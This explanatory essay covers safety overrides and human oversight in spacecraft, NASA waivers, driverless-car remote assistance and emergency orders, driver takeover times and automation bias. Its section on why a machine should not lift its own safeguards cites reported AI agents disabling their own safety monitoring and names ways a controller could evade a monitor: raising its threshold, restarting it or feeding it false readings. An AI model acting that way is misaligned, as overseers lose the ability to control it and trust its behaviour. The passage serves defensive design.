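This bypass ends as soon as the technician releases the switch, so nobody can leave it on by accident. The switch protects only the person holding it, so anyone else inside the fence needs their own. The robot returns to automatic work only after everyone has left, someone has closed the gate, and someone outside has given a separate start command.

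### Spacecraft that must not stop

The teaching robot can operate without its fence if it is easy to stop, because stopping is harmless. Stopping can be harmful for a spacecraft trying to enter orbit. When something goes wrong, most spacecraft enter a safe mode, in which they keep their batteries charged and their temperature steady and wait for instructions. *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, makes reaching a safe state in which controllers can command the spacecraft the main aim of automatic fault protection, except during critical events.

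NASA's LADEE probe faced such an event in October 2013, when it had to fire its engine to enter orbit around the Moon. *LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver*, by Cannon, Berg and colleagues, describes the engineers' plan. With a five-minute delay, the mission would have missed some of its scientific goals, and with a delay of more than 20 minutes, it would have missed all of them. Safe mode would have turned the probe away from the direction it needed for the burn.

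The team therefore set most of the automatic fault responses to "report only", so that a fault would display a message on an operator's screen without turning the probe away from the right direction. For example, the control system normally aborted a burn if the probe pointed more than 10 degrees off course, and the team raised that limit to 180 degrees.

The team left some safeguards on, so a few failures still restarted the computer. They also made one response stronger. If the software that worked out the probe's orientation stopped, the computer would now restart instead of only sending a message. After any restart, the probe would now turn on its equipment and get ready for the burn instead of entering safe mode.

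People and prepared commands took over much of the work of the suspended responses:

- A second systems engineer watched for the faults on a prepared list and was ready to recommend a response.
- The team stored sequences of commands on the probe, so that one signal from the ground could start a complete repair.
- If the engine failed to start, the controllers would apply all five likely fixes without stopping to find out which fault had occurred.
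- Because stopping a good burn would have been so costly, they would act only if at least four of five signals showed that the engine was not firing.

The team practised handling faults in simulations and in a four-day test before launch. They put the special restart instructions in a separate copy of the software, so that a mistake there could not affect the rest of the mission, and went back to the normal copy after the burn.

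The burn succeeded without a fault, so the suspension did no harm on that occasion, but the substitute protection was not tested because nobody had to use it. The probe also lost contact when it passed behind the Moon and regained it only about five minutes before the burn. During the blackout it depended on its own equipment, however many staff were on duty. NASA's software handbook recommends more autonomy in such periods, with fault protection that restores the needed functions by itself. LADEE's builders were limited in how far they could follow that advice because they had accepted a probe with few spare parts.

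### Who may grant a waiver

The LADEE team suspended its safeguards for one manoeuvre. But a waiver, which is formal permission to depart from a technical requirement, can last for years, so it matters even more who grants it.

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had also come off on earlier flights, and the shuttle programme had gradually accepted it.

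The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority with the sole right to waive technical standards. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently check that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted in Warwick's article on the findings for Flight International.

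A project manager who refuses a waiver sees the consequences immediately, as a missed date or a larger bill, while any harm from granting it may not appear for years. Suppose a waiver adds a 1 in 200 chance of losing the vehicle on each flight. There is a 90% chance that the next 20 flights will all avoid that loss, and the waiver will look more reasonable after each success. This can mislead even an honest and competent manager, so choosing better managers does not solve the problem.

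The manager knows the project best and so should propose the waiver, explain why it is needed and offer substitute protection. An independent engineer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. This takes longer, and an engineer with no responsibility for the schedule may refuse too readily. An agreed deadline for decisions and a way to appeal outside the project would reduce both problems.

NASA adopted the idea as "technical authority". According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, it has three branches, for engineering, safety and health, and covers all space flight programmes. SpaceRef records that a group that checked NASA's progress before shuttle flights resumed found the change took technical requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control and provided a check on waivers.

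The separation needs continued support. In a crewed test flight in 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. EarthSky quotes a 2026 letter in which NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that nobody had declared a mishap, although the costs were a hundred times the threshold for the most serious class. Concern for the programme's reputation had influenced that decision, and the programme had at first investigated itself. The decision not to declare a mishap was the kind of judgement that the Columbia board wanted to take away from programmes, although it was not a waiver.

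NASA has since put the flight in the most serious class. In February 2026 its safety advisory panel listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, lists the panel's principles for technical authority. The first is independence from cost and schedule pressure, and another is adequate resources.

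### Why a machine should not lift its own safeguards

A routine controller is in a worse position than a project manager to judge whether its own exceptions are justified. The monitor exists because the controller may be wrong, and an error that makes a dangerous action look right to the controller can also make the monitor look like an obstacle.

Suppose a controller proposes something dangerous in one of every 1,000 decisions, and the monitor misses 1% of those proposals. A dangerous action then gets through once in 100,000 decisions. If the controller can also switch the monitor off, and does so for a fifth of its dangerous proposals, the rate rises to about once in 4,800. Tests run with the monitor switched on would not reveal this increase.

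A controller can bypass a safeguard without bad intentions. OpenAI has described cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, October 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). An order to finish a job should never count as approval for a bypass. Approval should name the safeguard and the time limit, and come from a person through an account that the controller cannot use.

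Even without using the off switch, a controller could effectively disable the monitor by raising its threshold, restarting it with other settings or feeding it false sensor readings. Designers have to block these routes too, and the monitor should raise an alarm if its settings change without an approved request.

The controller can safely be allowed to request a bypass, giving the reason, and to end one early, provided that restoring the safeguard cannot itself cause harm. An automatic start-up bypass is also acceptable, because engineers have approved its conditions in advance, but the safety system must check those conditions with its own sensors. If it relied on the controller to report a start-up, the controller could lift the safeguard at any time by reporting one.

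## Remote staff and emergency officials: the case of driverless cars

A controller that is not allowed to lift its own safeguards must refer the decision to someone who is. A driverless car sends its requests to remote staff, who may be thousands of miles away, see the street mainly through the car's sensors, and usually reply within seconds. Police officers and firefighters can see the street directly, but they need a way to give orders to a car with no driver.

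### Advice and remote driving

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, defines two remote jobs that California's rules distinguish. A remote assistant offers information or advice when the car meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant can also give the car a new goal, or alert it that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. A remote driver does part or all of the driving in real time. California DMV's *Express Terms*, a draft of the rules, lists braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear as examples of driving tasks.

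If a fallen branch blocks the lane, a remote assistant might tell the car that it may cross the centre line. The car still chooses its path and speed, and it waits if another car is coming. A remote driver would steer the car around the branch. If an assistant takes ten seconds to answer, a stopped car just waits longer, but if a remote driver reacts half a second late, the car may hit something.

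Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, says its remote staff only assist its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), staff do not watch the cars continuously. The car sends a question, and its software can use or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

A US-based Event Response Team has wider powers. It deals with emergency crews and the aftermath of collisions. It can also prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, although Waymo told Congress that this had happened only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

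Tesla goes further and lets remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph. The company disclosed this in reply to US Senator Edward J. Markey, who had written to seven developers of driverless vehicles. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, summarises the replies. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Markey is a critic of the industry, but the report takes its figures from the companies.

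### How much the delay matters

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the office. Waymo gave a median of 150 milliseconds each way for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Typical figures at the other companies ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 for signals from Motional's cars to its staff. The worst cases were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

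Remote driving is much more sensitive to this delay. The picture has to reach the office and the command has to travel back, so the round trip would take 0.3 seconds at Waymo's US latency. At 10 mph, a car covers 1.3 m in that time. If the remote driver needs another second to react, the car travels nearly 6 m before it begins to respond. At 30 mph it would travel more than 17 m, which is a good reason to limit remote driving to low speeds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance.

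When a stopped car is waiting for advice, the extra distance to an overseas office adds about 0.2 seconds to an exchange that already takes several seconds. Losing the connection altogether matters more. Several companies said that a car unable to reach its remote staff in time would bring itself to a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road. This works only if the car can get there without the advice it requested.

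About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office argues that these licences do not show knowledge of US traffic law, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles accepts foreign licences for remote staff. But an agent in Michigan made the most instructive mistake so far.

### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children on a street with no central divider in Austin, Texas. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop in this situation.

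1. The bus stopped with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
6. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
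7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally within those few moments. But the car had already correctly stopped, and it would probably have stayed there if nobody had answered.

The agent's "No" acted as a permissive override, because it released the car from a stop that the law required. The agent may not have realized this, because the question was phrased as a factual one and did not indicate that "No" would send the car past children boarding a bus. The question also combined two facts, so the car could not determine whether "No" meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have allowed the car to check each answer against its camera images.

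The car itself should have been the second check. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo made the weaker claim that the car "can" reject suggestions.

A car can reliably reject some kinds of bad advice. If an assistant suggests a path through a parked lorry, the car can refuse because its scanner detects the lorry. In Austin, however, the advice was about how to interpret what the car had detected. The car presumably requested help because its software could not reliably determine whether the rule for school buses applied, so it had little basis for overruling a confident answer.

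One case shows that this check can fail, but not how often. To estimate that, a company would need to know how often its agents give wrong answers and how often its cars refuse them. It could measure the refusal rate by fault injection, sending wrong answers to simulated cars and counting how many they refuse. Wrong answers about signals, closed roads and police directions should make up a large part of the test, because the car's obstacle detection offers little help with them.

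A second agent would be of limited help, because the same poor image could mislead both agents. A stricter rule seems better for this case. Once the car has stopped for a possible school bus, it should stay stopped until the bus drives off or the car's own cameras clearly show that the signals are off. The delay would usually be short.

The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. If the signals were on throughout, a delay of a fraction of a second could hardly have mattered, although a blurred or badly framed picture might have. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says the final report will probably take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB can then make recommendations but cannot enforce them.

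### A software fix that left the human error

A month before the Austin event, Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars over a fault that led some of them to pass school buses. It described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Some cars stopped for a bus and then set off again while its signals were still on. Waymo had designed the software not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, it sometimes concluded that the car was in the bus's way.

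Waymo installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025, so the Austin car had the new software when it set off in response to the agent's answer. The fix dealt with cars that released themselves too soon, but a person could still release them by mistake.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the company's software update had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency also wants to know what caused the later incidents, so its query could cover answers from remote staff as well as software.

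Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of the period, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation. Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see the cars.

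### The San Francisco blackout

The Austin agent answered one question wrongly. On 20 December 2025, after a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city, Waymo's staff in effect received too many questions to answer in time.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the cars sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution left over from the company's early operations. During the outage, many cars sent these requests at once, and the backlog left some of them standing in traffic.

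The California State Assembly paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the number of separate cars may be much lower, because a car that stopped at several junctions would count several times in the Assembly's figure.

Some of the stops had serious effects. SFCTA reports that:

- people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and first responders dealt with at least two of them
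- Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes
- they also blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation

City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company's chief executive. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups.

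At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers on the first responder hotline. Officials trying to report stranded cars were therefore delayed by the same surge that had stranded them. This is a common-cause failure in the organisation rather than the equipment. A separate telephone number does not prevent it if the same staff or systems handle both the hotline and the cars' requests.

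A few people assigned only to the officials' calls could have handled them. Even if all 31 calls had come in within one hour and each had taken five minutes, they would have kept fewer than three people busy on average.

Overload may not be the whole explanation. Soon after the event, the legal scholar Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the power cut might have disrupted wireless links, or that the cars might have rejected every suggestion staff could make. Waymo's later statement supports a third idea of Smith's, that the company could not manage a queue larger than its staff could serve. Photographs also showed robotaxis blocking one another, so answering a car in the middle of a jam would not have helped until the car in front moved.

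### Working out the queue

The companies do not publish their request rates, so every figure in this example except the 70 agents is invented. Suppose that on an ordinary day each of Waymo's 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, and an agent needs 30 seconds to answer it. The 50 requests a minute would keep 25 agents busy, so the 70 on duty seem to be plenty.

Now suppose a blackout affects 1,000 cars, and each needs an answer from a remote agent after every three minutes of driving. Suppose also that all 70 agents work only on these requests.

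- The cars send about 333 requests a minute.
- The agents clear 140 a minute.
- The backlog therefore grows by 193 a minute at first.

The backlog cannot keep growing at that rate, because a waiting car does not send new questions. It levels off when 580 cars are standing in the street. The other 420 then send 140 questions a minute, which is as many as the agents can clear. Each question now takes just over four minutes to resolve, although answering it still takes 30 seconds.

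Average demand is a poor guide to staffing because the cars' requests for help are not independent. A single power cut, flood or football match can cause hundreds of cars to request help with the same problem at once.

### More staff, fewer questions or a better default

The same invented blackout allows a rough comparison of the remedies:

| Change | Cars standing at once | Time per question | Main drawback |
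|---|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | 4.1 minutes | The streets fill with stopped cars |
| Twice as many agents | 160 | 34 seconds | Most of them have little to do on an ordinary day |
| Half as many questions | 160 | 69 seconds | The car decides more doubtful cases alone |
| Triage, with urgent cases first | 580 | About 30 seconds if urgent, longer for the rest | Someone has to know which cases are urgent |
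| Treat the junction as a four-way stop after one minute without an answer | 250 at most | 60 seconds at most | Suits dark signals but not school buses |

Hiring more agents is the simplest remedy, but they must be available within minutes of a power cut. The cost also grows with the fleet. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars, which would need about 470 agents on duty at the February 2026 ratio of agents to cars, not counting extra agents for emergencies.

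Reducing the number of questions that cars send to remote agents costs less and works immediately. Waymo has chosen this approach for blackouts and is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company can check whether this is safe by looking at the agents' past answers. If agents confirmed nearly every crossing that the cars proposed, the questions added little protection. If agents often said "wait", the cars still need the advice or a better way to judge the junction.

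Triage can reduce an ambulance's delay, even though it does not shorten the queue of requests. With 70 agents each taking 30 seconds per request, one becomes free about every 0.4 seconds, so an urgent request at the front of the queue hardly waits. Urgent requests are difficult to identify because a car may not know that it is blocking an ambulance, so a dispatcher's call has to move that car's request to the front. If several cars have blocked one another, staff should start with whichever one has room to move. Waymo told the city that it had created a triage system and increased training for its hotline staff. It declined to tell city supervisors when it would have more capacity, or how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

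A good default limits the harm when every other remedy fails. It has to depend on the question, as in the last column of the warehouse decision table. At a dark signal, the car can follow the four-way rule while its sensors keep checking for cross traffic. At a school bus, it should stay stopped. If it has stopped on a tram line or in front of a fire station, it should move out of the way before asking.

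A car's classification also depends on what it does while it waits. On the scale engineers use to rate driving automation, a level 4 car must reach a safe stop without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. On this view, such a pause does not count as a safe stop.

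It probably makes sense for a company like Waymo to first improve its cars' default behavior and reduce the number of questions they ask remote staff, then hire enough staff to handle the requests that remain. Staff who are answering unnecessary questions could be helping with blocked ambulances instead.

### What officials in California can order

California passed a law on driverless cars and emergency crews in 2024, before the blackout, but its main requirements took effect afterwards. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to staff a dedicated emergency line whenever their cars are on public roads. Someone who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. An official standing near a car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a two-way voice link.

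The person who answers also needs the power to act, because someone who could only pass on a message would not have cleared the ambulance's path, however quickly they answered. Under the 2026 rules, remote assistants and remote drivers must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. If the car has an override system that lets someone take manual control, remote staff must be able to help responders use it.

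Officials can also close an area to driverless cars. Under the draft text, the closure message identifies the place and gives an initial duration, which an official can extend. The company then has the two minutes described earlier to direct its fleet to leave or stay away. The deadline covers only that instruction, and a car in heavy traffic may need much longer to leave. During a blackout, it might also have to request advice on the way out. A closure therefore works best if officials issue it before the cars reach the scene.

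The state regulator could previously only leave a company's permit alone, suspend it or revoke it. It can now also limit the size of the fleet, where and when it operates, and the weather it may drive in. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones, but the cars continued to operate in cities (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

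Austin's school district had no comparable power. In November 2025 it cited 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children commonly board and leave buses. An NHTSA official then emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Koopman reports that Waymo refused the district's request. The district had the best evidence of the problem but could only ask, and Waymo would lose income by agreeing. If the district had had a formal way to take its request to a regulator with the power to impose a temporary limit, a party with less financial stake in the outcome could have made the decision.

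California's reporting rules may still miss much of what happened in the blackout. They require companies to report "immobilizations", which are stops in a traffic lane where someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes, receives an answer from remote staff and drives on would apparently not count. On that reading, companies would not have to report most of the blackout's 1,593 long stops. A regulator who wants to know whether a company has enough remote staff should also ask for the number of requests, the waiting times and the longest stops.

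### Checking who gave the order

California's draft definition of an emergency response official includes dispatchers, first responders and police officers, so many thousands of people may issue these orders. An impostor could issue a false closure order to clear competitors' cars from a busy district or strand passengers. But a slow identity check could let cars drive into a real fire.

The company and the public agencies can do most of the checking beforehand. A workable procedure might be:

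1. Each agency registers its dispatch centre, and the two sides exchange digital keys.
2. Every closure message carries a signature, a time, a location and an expiry, so that nobody can alter it or reuse an old one.
3. If an order comes by telephone, the company calls the dispatch centre back on a number it already holds.
4. While that check is under way, the company stops sending new cars into the area.
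5. The company records who gave the order and tells the agency when its cars have left.

The fourth step treats restrictive and permissive orders differently. Keeping new cars out for two minutes because of a false report costs a few fares. An order to drive through a red light or onto a closed road could injure someone, so the company should confirm it first unless the car can establish that a real officer is directing traffic. Someone senior should still confirm any unusually large or long closure, because a false closure of the whole city could leave people without transport during an evacuation.

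An order given in the street is harder to authenticate. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Anyone with a cone could therefore issue a restrictive override, with no identity check or expiry. Stopping for an unexpected object is sensible, but the car needs a way to get help and to resume driving once staff have checked that nobody is in danger.

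Hand signals cause a similar problem. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, or if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. A cautious car would obey anyone's signal to stop but require better evidence before obeying a signal to break a traffic rule. But if it asks remote staff for that evidence at every junction with a police officer, requests will queue up again.

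Waymo's cars have had trouble even with genuine officers. In November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of them because they could stop for an officer's hand signal but then fail to stay stopped. A separate recall on the same day covered how the cars handled closed freeway lanes. In one incident, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Rivers reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. Waymo had fixed the hand-signal fault before it filed the recalls, but its only fix for the closed-lane fault was a temporary one, keeping its cars off freeways.

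In the hand-signal fault and both kinds of school-bus failure, the car stopped correctly but moved again too soon. An officer may lower one arm to speak into a radio, for example, without signalling the car to go. Designers should therefore test separately whether a car recognises an order to stop and whether it recognises when that order has ended.

### Federal action

NHTSA has begun to put pressure on the whole industry. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The agency planned to meet with developers that month, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

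Morrison also objected to relying on emergency crews to move stranded cars, since they do not bring spare drivers. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA plans standards for how driverless cars must behave, with tests to measure performance, and aims to finish them before President Trump's term ends. Those tests could show whether a car recognises a fire engine, but testing whether the company's office can cope with a citywide blackout would require a different exercise, involving staff and telephones as well as cars.

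Remote staff have received more attention in Congress. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote assistance operations. In May 2026, a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would regulate driverless trucks and buses used in interstate commerce. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that the bill would require remote drivers and certain other remote staff to be in the United States. Time spent monitoring a vehicle would count towards the legal limit on driving hours. Despite the article's title, the full House had not yet voted when the article appeared in June.

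The SELF DRIVE Act, a separate bill on driverless vehicles in general, advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. It would limit the authority of state and local governments, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Depending on its final wording, it could affect powers like California's.

Under the truck bill, a committee would also consider limiting how many vehicles one remote person may be responsible for. A fixed ratio is easy to inspect, but it would not have revealed the weakness in the blackout example, where the same 70 agents had time to spare on an ordinary day. A limit on waiting time would be more useful. A company might have to show in a drill that it can still answer urgent requests within 30 seconds when a third of its cars in one city request help at once.

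## Testing whether people can use their authority in time

An answer within 30 seconds helps only if it is right and comes before the harm does. The remote agent in Austin, for example, replied to a waiting car but gave the wrong answer. Before designers rely on a person to overrule a machine, they should test how long that person takes to decide and how often the decision is correct.

### Five steps and one deadline

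A person who overrides a machine has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. The machine then has to respond. Each step takes time, and the total must be shorter than the time left before the harm.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how little time there can be. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 44 mph while an operator sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the timing. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was 243 feet away, and from there an attentive operator should have seen her. The steps might then have taken:

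| Step | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator sees someone in the next lane | 0.5 s |
| Understand | The operator realises that the car is not going to brake | 0.4 s |
| Decide | The operator chooses to brake | 0.3 s |
| Act | The operator presses the pedal, with one foot already above it | 0.3 s |
| Take effect | The car stops from 44 mph | 2.1 s |
| Total | | 3.6 s |

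The stopping time is the NTSB's, and the other four are illustrative. The total leaves 0.3 seconds to spare.

The NTSB calculated that the operator had to brake within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight. It seems to have subtracted the stopping time from the time to impact, which is cautious because a car takes longer to cover the same distance while braking. Based on the car's stopping distance of about 70 feet, the operator had about 2.6 seconds to start braking. Even then, looking away for little more than a second at the wrong moment would have left too little time to stop.

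Understanding the situation can take longer than in ordinary driving, because an operator who sees a pedestrian first has to work out whether the car will brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so they had a reason to wait.

### The operator in Tempe

About six seconds before the impact, the operator looked down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up with about one second left, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit and killed the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked afterwards.

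The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to then delay braking for one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and it did not alert the operator during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

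The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But Uber had also made the operator's failure more likely and its consequences worse:

- About five months earlier, it had replaced crews of two with single operators.
- It switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path, its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the others. Volvo assumed ideal sensors.
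- Supervisors rarely checked the video from inside the cars. On this trip, the operator had spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down.

Nineteen minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control within three seconds of an alert, but Uber relied on her to notice danger without one. Three seconds would have been fast enough if the software had alerted her when it first detected the pedestrian. But operators would soon have learned to ignore alerts that sounded for every unidentified object.

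Uber later went back to two operators, kept the factory braking on, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had described this problem 35 years earlier, mainly for process plants. The argument has several steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, and leave operators with the rest, including the abnormal cases.
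2. Operators who seldom control the plant lose their skill, although an abnormal case demands more skill than usual.
3. Good decisions depend on a mental picture of what the plant has been doing. Some manual operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up. Someone who has to take over suddenly does not have it.
4. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour.
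5. Designers install the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because it gives people the least practice. She suggests a short period of manual control in each shift, or else practice on a simulator. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

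Bainbridge drew on existing studies and examples rather than reporting a new experiment. Research on automated driving has since tested her claims about attention much more thoroughly than those about lost skill.

### How long drivers need

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after an alert or a critical event on the road. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

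| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Doing a visual task with both hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| An alert by sound or vibration instead of a visual one | 1.41 s faster |

The last row is based on five or fewer studies. The gain from a single earlier takeover is encouraging for anyone planning drills and fits Bainbridge's point about practice, although a simulator session cannot show what happens to a person's skill over several years. The evidence on attention does not all agree either. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated driving as mixed.

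*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that some drivers could have taken much longer than the average times suggest, and that collisions come from these outliers. In one experiment, young drivers who were reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a skewed (log-normal) distribution, about one driver in 20 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 100 nearly 10.

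Many studies allow a distracted driver seven seconds to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found signs that this is often too short. In the studies they compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, but the recommended allowance was 6 seconds longer than that because drivers also need time to steady the car and complete a manoeuvre. In Tempe, only 5.6 seconds passed between the first detection and the impact. If a request comes much earlier, however, drivers may treat it as a false alarm.

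Only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' vehicles. These took about 1.14 seconds on average, presumably so little time because the people in the vehicles were test drivers watching the road.

Drivers who take over quickly may still do it badly. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste may cause some of these crashes, but a difficult situation could also cause both a quick reaction and a crash. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, drivers reacted faster in urgent situations, but in the newer one they took longer after urgent requests. Liang and colleagues found no accepted measure of a good takeover, which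 makes such results hard to compare.

### Accepting wrong advice

People who have plenty of time may still approve a machine's mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to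 19.7). No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

A warning can recover some of the loss. In a later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other language models, so they would probably help least with errors that all the models share.

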